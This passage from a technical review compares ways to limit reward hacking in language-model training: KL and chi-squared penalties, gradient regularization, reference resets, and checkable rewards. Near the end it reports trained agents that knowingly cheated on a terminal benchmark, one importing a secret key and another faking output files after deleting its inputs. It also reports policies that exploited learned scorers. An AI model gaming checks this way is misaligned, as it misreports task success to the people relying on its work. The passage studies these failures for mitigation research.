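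The proposed remedy, which has no practical version yet, keeps the KL limit but changes the reference model. A "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it, and requests help from a person with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within the KL limit relative to this imitator is also within that limit relative to the trusted person.

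In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that rewards also become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The counterargument was that people can sensibly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves. Another reader suggested measuring drift on a summary of the conversation as well as on its tokens, since a teacher who never speaks would look strange in a summary even if each silent turn incurs little penalty.

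## Experiments that replaced the KL penalty with other constraints

Two groups report better results with other constraints than with a KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) still penalized drift from the reference policy but measured it with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors responses that are rare under the reference policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on drift and penalized steep changes in reward instead. Both groups used small models, and neither compared its method with the form of KL penalty that PPO normally uses.

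### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Reward hacking usually means exploiting flaws in a proxy reward, but the term is hard to define exactly. A policy trained on the negative of the true reward would perform terribly, yet nobody would say it had hacked a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference model.

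One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. A car trained on the proxy learned to stop on an on-ramp and stay there. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, but the cars stuck behind it never arrived.

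The definition suits RLHF because a reward model that is accurate on the reference model's responses automatically satisfies it. It is also lenient, since a policy can be well past its peak true reward without counting as hacked, as long as its true reward is still higher than the reference model's. In the invented example based on OpenAI's 2022 formula, true reward peaked at 20 nats, but the policy would not count as hacked until 148 nats.

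### Chi-squared divergence and the lower bound

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1

where the average is over the policy's responses. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.1 and shrinks everything else in proportion. The ratio for that response is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If the response had started at one in a million, the KL divergence would be 1.06 nats, about three times as much, and the chi-squared divergence would be about 10,000.

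Let c be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and measure both in standard deviations over the reference model's responses. If the policy's average proxy reward is g above the reference model's, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · ( g − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) )

The proof starts by shifting and scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. Then r − c·r\* has mean 0 and variance 1 − c² under that model. Its mean under the policy is the sum over responses of (π − π_ref)(r − c·r\*), which is at most √(1 − c²) · √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the bound.

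No similar bound is possible with KL divergence, because a correlation limits only the variance of the reward model's error. A moderate error on an uncommon response can produce the same variance as a much larger error on a much rarer one. Suppose the reward model misjudges only one response, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.3 over the reference model's output. If the response has a probability of one in a thousand, the error is 9.5 points, and a policy can gain one point of false reward by giving that response about 11 percent of the time. If the probability is one in a billion, the error is about 9,500 points, and the policy needs to give the response only once in 9,500 times. The KL divergence falls from 0.40 nats in the first case to 0.001 in the second, while the chi-squared divergence is 11 in both. The heavy-tailed error theorem depends on this same weakness of KL divergence.

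The bound is cautious. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.9, raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 is guaranteed to improve true reward only if the average proxy reward rises by more than 1.37 standard deviations. A response that scores 3 standard deviations above average would raise it by only about 0.3 standard deviations. The bound then guarantees only that true reward won't fall by more than about 1.2 standard deviations.

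Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticize this guarantee as weak. They assume the worst true reward compatible with the correlation, which gives

gain in true reward ≥ c·g − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the same example, this lowers the largest possible fall to about 1.1 standard deviations. But both bounds become positive at the same point, g = √((1 − c²)·χ²), so the newer one doesn't identify any more policies as safe. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the original bound can stay at or below zero even when some policy would improve both rewards. Optimizing the original bound can therefore rule out reward hacking without making any progress.

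### Coverage of the training data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach chi-squared divergence from a different starting point. They ask whether overoptimization is unavoidable when the comparisons don't cover every possible response, or whether existing methods use the data poorly. They conclude that overoptimization is partly due to the methods, because KL regularization is too weak.

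How well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference model's responses to a new policy's depends on chi-squared divergence:

average error under the policy ≤ √( mean squared error under the reference model · (1 + χ²) )

If the mean squared error is 0.01, the policy that raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 can have an average error of at most 0.33. If that probability had started at one in a million, the upper limit on the average error would be 10. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes a policy for relying on scores that the data barely supports.

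The two penalties also differ in how far they let the optimal policy move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy make a response up to roughly exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With the chi-squared term that Huang and colleagues add, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

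χPO changes one line of DPO and is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data covers well. Methods such as DPO need data that covers every policy they might produce. However, the number of comparisons χPO's guarantee requires grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best coefficient depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. χPO also keeps a small KL term, because the derivation doesn't work without one. These are worst-case results, so they show that a KL penalty can fail but not how often it does.

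### Chi-squared against KL in RLHF

For their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues reused the set-up from Coste and colleagues' ensemble study. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 supplied the true reward. They trained policies with nine coefficients for each penalty and five random seeds for each coefficient. The table gives the median true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

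| Penalty coefficient | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

At their best coefficients, the chi-squared and KL penalties differ by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The range of workable coefficients is better evidence for chi-squared, which beat the reference model at five of its nine coefficients, compared with two for KL. A wider range matters to a developer who can't measure true reward and has to guess a coefficient.

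The team also had GPT-4o-mini compare the best policies' responses with the reference model's. The median win rate was 52.8 percent with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5 percent with the KL penalty. All five chi-squared runs were between 52 and 54 percent, but one KL run fell to 12 percent.

The search tried the same number of values for each penalty, spaced about a factor of three apart. The best value for the KL penalty is next to a steep drop, so a finer search might have found a better or more stable one.

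A more serious problem is that the team added the KL penalty to the loss using GRPO's k3 estimate, whose coefficient on the gradient never exceeds 1. The chi-squared term's coefficient is about 100 for a response that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the reference model does. The KL penalty therefore stopped getting stronger just where a policy would be exploiting rare responses. This may explain some of the collapses, but nobody has repeated the comparison with PPO's usual penalty.

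The results also don't test the lower bound closely. The theory penalizes the square root of the divergence, with a coefficient of √(1 − c²) standard deviations of proxy reward, or 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9. The RLHF runs penalized the divergence itself, and the best coefficient was about a thousandth of a standard deviation. At the two largest coefficients, the policies did slightly worse than the reference model. The theorem therefore probably gave no guarantee for the best policies, although the experiment does support penalizing rare responses heavily.

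No people judged these responses, and the team found that the 8-billion-parameter reward model could also be hacked with enough optimization. It is also unclear whether the advantage would hold at a larger scale. The proxy was a twentieth of the policy's size, which makes it unusually easy to exploit. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that a weaker KL penalty was enough with larger reward models, so chi-squared might help less with a better proxy.

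### Actions and their consequences

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies for traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and a small grid world. In these environments, they could compare policies by the actions they chose in each situation, or by their occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there over time.

The difference between penalizing actions and penalizing the occupancy measure mattered most for insulin. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less at each step looked much like the reference policy. Over time, those small reductions pushed the simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), and the best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. Applying the KL penalty to the occupancy measure instead raised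 the score to −48.9, while replacing KL with chi-squared there raised it only a little further, to −47.6.

The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. They prove that, in general, a penalty on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever standard divergence it uses.

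### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues let the policy drift as far as it likes. Let J be the average proxy reward as a function of the policy's weights. The gradient ∇J shows how quickly J changes as each weight changes. Gradient regularization maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where ‖∇J‖² is the squared length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At an exact peak the gradient is zero, whether the peak is sharp or flat. The penalty acts on the way there, by discouraging the policy from climbing the steep slopes around a sharp peak.

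The argument that flat peaks are safer assumes that similar responses should have similar true quality. If the reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5, while the proxy rewards differ by more than 3. People would then prefer either response at most 62 percent of the time, but the reward model predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring one more than 95 percent of the time. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs raise the reward model's loss by at least 0.22 times their share of all pairs. They also show, under some assumptions, that a policy at a flat peak rarely produces these pairs.

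This result gives only a lower bound on the reward model's error. Avoiding sharp peaks removes one source of error, but the reward model can still be wrong over a wide, flat region, as the team acknowledges. The preference for copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 experiment was probably this kind of error, since the labelers favored copying so consistently. The proof also assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, while text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance.

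The team estimates the extra term by moving the weights a small step along the gradient and recomputing the gradient on the same responses. In their mathematics runs, this raised update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

### Resetting the reference model

A less direct way to reach flat regions is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Dai and colleagues had done this between training rounds in *Safe RLHF*. Ackermann and colleagues usually did it every 200 steps, without retraining the reward model.

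In theory, a reset should be no different from a weaker penalty. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k stages the optimal policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( k·r(x,y)/β )

which is the optimum for a single stage with the coefficient β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 have the same target as one stage at β = 0.06.

Resets did better in practice. On Reddit summaries, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy above the human-written ones 78.1 percent of the time with resets, and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference model. Resets also did clearly better for two of the other three models, and half a point worse for the third. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference model helped, but not as much.

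Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training. Within each stage, the reward levels off first. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next stage then starts from a region where the reward is more reliable. The measurements show these changes happening together, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that flatness causes the higher accuracy.

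### The four-way comparison

The main comparison used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes. The policies were trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without some of its normalization. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the preferred responses used to train the reward models, and later judged the policies against reference answers. The table gives the resulting win rates.

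| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization alone | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty clearly beat training without regularization, even though the team stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, a KL penalty had earned no more true reward than training without one and stopping at the same KL divergence. The results may differ because Dr. GRPO took only one update per batch in the later experiment, so PPO's clipping did not restrain any of the runs.

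The team repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new supervised models and reward models. Gradient regularization had the highest win rate in two of the three repetitions. In the other, which had the most accurate reward model, resets reached 42.4 percent, gradient regularization 40.2 percent and the KL penalty 38.5 percent. Averaged over all three, the win rate was 32.6 percent for gradient regularization, 30.6 percent for resets and 30.4 percent for the KL penalty. Each method's results varied by at least 12 points between repetitions, so an average lead of 2 points is weak evidence that gradient regularization is better.

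The comparison was fair to the KL penalty at the two smaller model sizes. The team tried five values of β and lists three of γ, though it reports a best γ of 0.03, which isn't among the three. It tuned the learning rate for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 3 billion parameters, where gradient regularization had its largest lead, the team tried only two values of β and one of γ. The KL penalty was also in the loss, as in the chi-squared study. *A Comedy of Estimators* had found that this gave lower accuracy than putting it in the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does.

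Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 Nano influenced both the reward model's training and the final evaluation. If it favors a certain style, the reward model learns that preference and the final evaluation rewards it. The win rates measure which method best satisfied this judge, so they can't reveal a flaw in the judge's preferences.

In a separate experiment, the team trained policies on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scoring the answers. It then measured accuracy independently, against the known solutions. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the scoring model, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In similar runs, a smaller policy produced extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The larger policy reached 55.5 percent with the KL penalty and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization.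 The team reused β and γ from earlier experiments without tuning them. It tried two learning rates for gradient regularization but doesn't report doing so for the KL penalty.

The summarization results are less favorable to gradient regularization. In tests of implementation details with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, it reached at most 58.4 percent. If that figure is the same kind of win rate as before, it is lower than the ordinary KL penalty's 62.2 percent and the 78.1 percent with resets. The paper doesn't compare these numbers, and the runs may have differed in length.

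The effect on larger models is hard to predict from these results. Gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty was widest for the 3-billion-parameter policy, which suggests it might grow with scale. But in the repeated runs, gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak, and larger projects usually have better reward models.

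## Training with checkable rewards: runs without a KL penalty

Many reasoning and coding models now learn from rewards that a program calculates, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program compares a final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on the model's code, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers who use this method often leave out the KL penalty.

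### Rewards that a program checks

A reward model learns from examples, so its scores are reliable only for text like those examples. A checker isn't trained on examples, so drift from the reference model doesn't make a sound checker less accurate. If the correct answer is 29, the program accepts 29 and rejects 28, even if the reasoning before the answer is in a style the reference model would almost never produce. The failure described by the heavy-tailed error theorem can't happen either, because no response can score above 1.

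Training with checkable rewards removes one of the main reasons for the KL penalty, though the penalty might still keep responses varied or preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

Many of these runs use GRPO, which does without PPO's value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward R_i with the group's average:

A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R)

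If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

Results from GRPO don't automatically apply to PPO, partly because the original GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss. Among the experiments with checkable rewards below, only *Echo Chamber* tested PPO at different values of β.

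### PPO at three penalty strengths

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text to see what reinforcement learning changes. The text included three sets of solved problems, each in its own format so that the team could tell which set a response imitated: short Python functions, code between special tags, and ordinary prose. They then ran PPO on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 by default and also tried 0 and 0.01.

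With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats shifted to writing almost only Python functions. This happened during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose the most. Removing the penalty gave similar accuracy on every mixture of training data tested.

With β = 0.01, the policy still preferred Python but kept some prose solutions. Its accuracy with one answer per question was about the same as at β = 0.001. When the policy had 64 attempts at each question, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt fell slightly by the end of training at β = 0.001 but stayed stable at β = 0.01.

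An invented example shows why a tenfold change in β can matter. Suppose the policy can only choose between two formats, which are equally common at the start and have fixed accuracies of 52 and 50 percent. The formula for the optimal policy gives odds of exp(0.02/β) in favour of the better format. At β = 0.01 the odds are about 7 to 1, so the other format still appears in roughly 12 percent of responses. At β = 0.001 they are nearly 500 million to 1, almost the same as with no penalty. The real runs also normalized the rewards and improved accuracy within each format, so the example explains the pattern but not the exact numbers.

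With GRPO, the policy converged on Python functions even at β = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because the penalty was in the loss. GRPO was also less stable, and its accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering.

A KL penalty can slow the loss of variety, but it doesn't make all correct solutions equally likely. Two correct solutions earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model does. If one was 900 times rarer than the other, it stays 900 times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the objective itself leads to a lack of variety in common settings, including weak regularization and equal checkable rewards.

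Training can still fail with an accurate checker, as *Echo Chamber* shows. When the training text contained eight passes over the tagged-code problems, PPO converged on that format even though Python functions had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. The drop came from concentrating on a worse way of solving the problems, not from exploiting errors in the checker. These models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the format PPO converged on changed with model size, so the details may not carry over to larger models.

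### Recipes that dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, had already proposed removing the penalty for reasoning models, and the results at β = 0 agree with that proposal. Several larger projects have since removed it.

One model trained without a KL penalty is GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to reason about mathematics, science and code, and to use tools. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO with the KL term removed "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards were 0 or 1, but some came from judge models rather than simple programs. The paper reports stable gains in all four areas but no comparison with a penalized run, so it doesn't show how much removing the term sped up improvement.

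Moonshot AI went further with its Kimi models, whose training recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, according to Lambert. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces the latest of these models, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At that size, omitting the reference model also saves a lot of memory.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training with and without a KL penalty. It presents a recipe for training agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward the policy earned. The final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0).

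The team doesn't give the size of either effect or the value of β, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a different value would have worked better. The team also reported the comparison before it repaired the tests for its training tasks, and a later review found most of those tests too weak. Some of the extra reward without a penalty may therefore have come from incomplete solutions that passed. Training without a penalty did work on independent benchmarks. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 21 to 33 percent.

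### Drift from the sampling model

Runs without a KL penalty still limit drift, but the drift is measured from a different model. Large projects usually generate responses with one piece of software, built for speed, and update the policy with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. In many systems the weights differ too, because the policy keeps learning while long responses are still being written. The *TMAX* recipe lets the two sets of weights get up to four steps apart.

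This matters because the training formula assumes that the samples come from the policy being updated, or that the difference between the sampling policy and that policy is known. Small discrepancies add up over a long response. If the two pieces of software give log-probabilities that differ by a random amount of about 0.01 per token, the typical total difference over 40,000 tokens is 0.01 × √40,000 = 2, so their probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of about 7.

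For each token, GLM-5's training algorithm limits the damage from the mismatch between the training and sampling software. It uses a ratio, ρ, which is the probability the training software assigns to the token divided by the probability the sampling software assigns to it. If ρ is between 1/2 and 2, the algorithm multiplies the token's contribution to the update by ρ to correct for the mismatch. Otherwise, it ignores the token.

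Ivison and colleagues use an algorithm called DPPO, which limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. They set the limit to 0.1 in their runs. The two rules can give different results, as these invented cases show.

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | Within GLM-5's limit? | Within DPPO's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | No | Yes |
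| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.20 | Yes | No |

Ratios become extreme most easily for rare tokens, where a tiny numerical error can look like a large change. Lambert says this problem motivated DPPO, and that Kimi K3 applies a similar limit to the logarithm of the ratio.

The mismatch can ruin a run quickly. GLM-5's model has a component that selects which earlier tokens to read. When the developers used selection routines that could give different results for the same input, performance dropped drastically after only a few steps. A slower routine that always gave the same result fixed the problem. In the *TMAX* project, higher numerical precision in the model's final layer greatly reduced the largest mismatches.

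Ivison and colleagues found that the instability got worse in long tasks, after about 10 turns between the model and the terminal. They saw none in early experiments with fewer than 5 turns. A KL penalty toward the starting model may slow the changes that lead to a collapse, but it also discourages useful changes and doesn't correct the mismatch between the two pieces of software.

Like PPO's clipping, these limits move with the policy, so they don't cap its total distance from the starting model. But that distance doesn't necessarily keep growing. Lambert shows a GRPO run at β = 0 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a checkable reward. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated.

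### Forgetting and "RL's Razor"

Training on a policy's own samples tends to keep it close to its starting point even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, which trains this way, with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates responses from elsewhere. According to Lambert's summary, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions to a new task with a small KL divergence from the original model. At the same performance on the new task, its policies had forgotten less of the model's earlier abilities than those from supervised fine-tuning.

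Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this relationship accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The source of the training samples explained the difference between the methods. Lowering the probability of bad responses, which reinforcement learning does and ordinary imitation doesn't, had no discernible effect.

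A short calculation shows why a model's own samples could help. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, and let π_c be the reference model restricted to its correct responses. For any policy π that always answers correctly,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π_c)

The second term is never negative, so π_c is the closest policy that always succeeds. If p is 0.25, its KL divergence is only 1.4 nats. Sampling from the model and reinforcing the correct responses pushes the policy toward π_c. A policy that imitates a teacher's solution also answers correctly, but if the model would write that solution once in a million attempts, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. Real training doesn't reach π_c exactly, as the loss of formats in *Echo Chamber* shows.

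Other results suggest that the penalty isn't always needed to preserve abilities. *TMAX* trained a 9-billion-parameter model only on terminal tasks. With terminal access, its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, still rose from 73 to 91 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, rose from 44 to 54 percent. But both tests require skills close to those it trained on, so they don't measure whether it became worse at writing stories or translating.

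PPO also trains on the policy's own samples, yet InstructGPT's policies lost much of their reading-comprehension ability. The kind of reward may explain this. With a 0-or-1 reward, the pressure to change fades once the policy answers a question correctly every time. With a reward model, some other response can usually score a little higher, so the pressure continues.

The high R² doesn't show that a KL penalty would prevent forgetting. When OpenAI's team raised β a hundredfold on a small InstructGPT model, the lost scores never fully recovered. *RL's Razor* also measures KL in the opposite direction from the penalty. It uses KL(π_ref ‖ π), which rises steeply when the policy stops giving responses the starting model used to give. The penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which increases much less when this happens. The finding is therefore better evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting than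 that the standard penalty prevents it.

Forgetting also remained a problem for GLM-5, whose developers trained it in several reinforcement learning stages. They found that later stages could erode skills from earlier ones, so they added a final stage to recover them. Checkpoints from the earlier stages serve as teachers. The policy responds to prompts from those stages, and each token's advantage is

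log( π_teacher(y_t|s_t) / π(y_t|s_t) )

This is the per-token KL penalty with β = 1, no other reward, and a teacher as the reference model. So the developers removed the penalty from reasoning training but later used the same quantity to repair forgetting. Unlike InstructGPT's penalty, their version also covers prompts that exercise the skills they want to restore.

### Gaps in the checks

A checker may be incomplete from the start, even though drift doesn't make it less accurate. A program that tests three inputs will accept code that works on those three and fails on all others. A policy that improves at passing the tests can find such gaps, just as it can exploit a reward model.

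Ivison and colleagues measured how common the gaps were in their own data. They had used one language model to write 14,601 terminal tasks, each with a test of the final result, and then used a second to review them. The second model flagged 76 percent of the tests as too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11 percent of the tasks for leaving the answer where the agent could find it. Only 8 percent had no flagged problem. The team had the second model rewrite the faulty tasks and dropped those it couldn't repair. These figures are one model's judgements, and nobody repeated the full review after the repairs.

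After training, the team lightly checked the 9-billion-parameter model's work on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear attempts to cheat. One task required an attack on a cipher to recover a secret key, but the agent imported the key from the program's internal data. The agent called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. In the other task, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored 0, but a weaker test might have rewarded them.

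A KL penalty would do little to prevent forbidden shortcuts if the reference model already takes them occasionally, as with the exaggerated refusals of Anthropic's early policies. If the reference model takes a shortcut in 1 of every 100 attempts, a policy that always takes it loses only 0.23 points at β = 0.05, while a successful shortcut gains up to a full point. Better tests address the problem directly, as better labels did for OpenAI's copied summaries.

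The penalty could make an extremely rare shortcut unprofitable, but sampling would seldom discover one in the first place.

### Tasks that still need learned rewards

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or a story is well written. For such tasks, developers still rely on human preferences or on models that imitate them, so the original reason for the KL penalty still applies. A learned judge can fail even on mathematics. In the gradient-regularization study, a policy exploited the language model that scored it until only 1.9 percent of the policy's answers were correct.

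GLM-5's training included a separate stage for general quality, from factual accuracy to empathy and role-playing. It combined three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that produce a score, and language models that write an evaluation. *GLM-5* reports that the language models are harder to exploit than the reward models but give noisier evaluations. The developers also used human experts' responses as examples of good style, because optimizing on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers. For this stage, the paper describes the mixture of rewards as the protection against exploitation and doesn't mention a KL penalty.

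The penalty remains available in current training software. In a tutorial for its Tinker training service, Thinking Machines recommends considering it and warns that unregularized training can cause reward hacking, forgetting and repetitive output. The tutorial adds the penalty to the advantage. Lambert notes that the open-instruct library applies it in the loss, with a fixed β of 0.05 by default. Ivison and colleagues built *TMAX* on open-instruct but set β to zero for terminal tasks. A default setting or a tutorial is weaker evidence than a published recipe for a current assistant, since it shows only that developers still expect some users to need a penalty.
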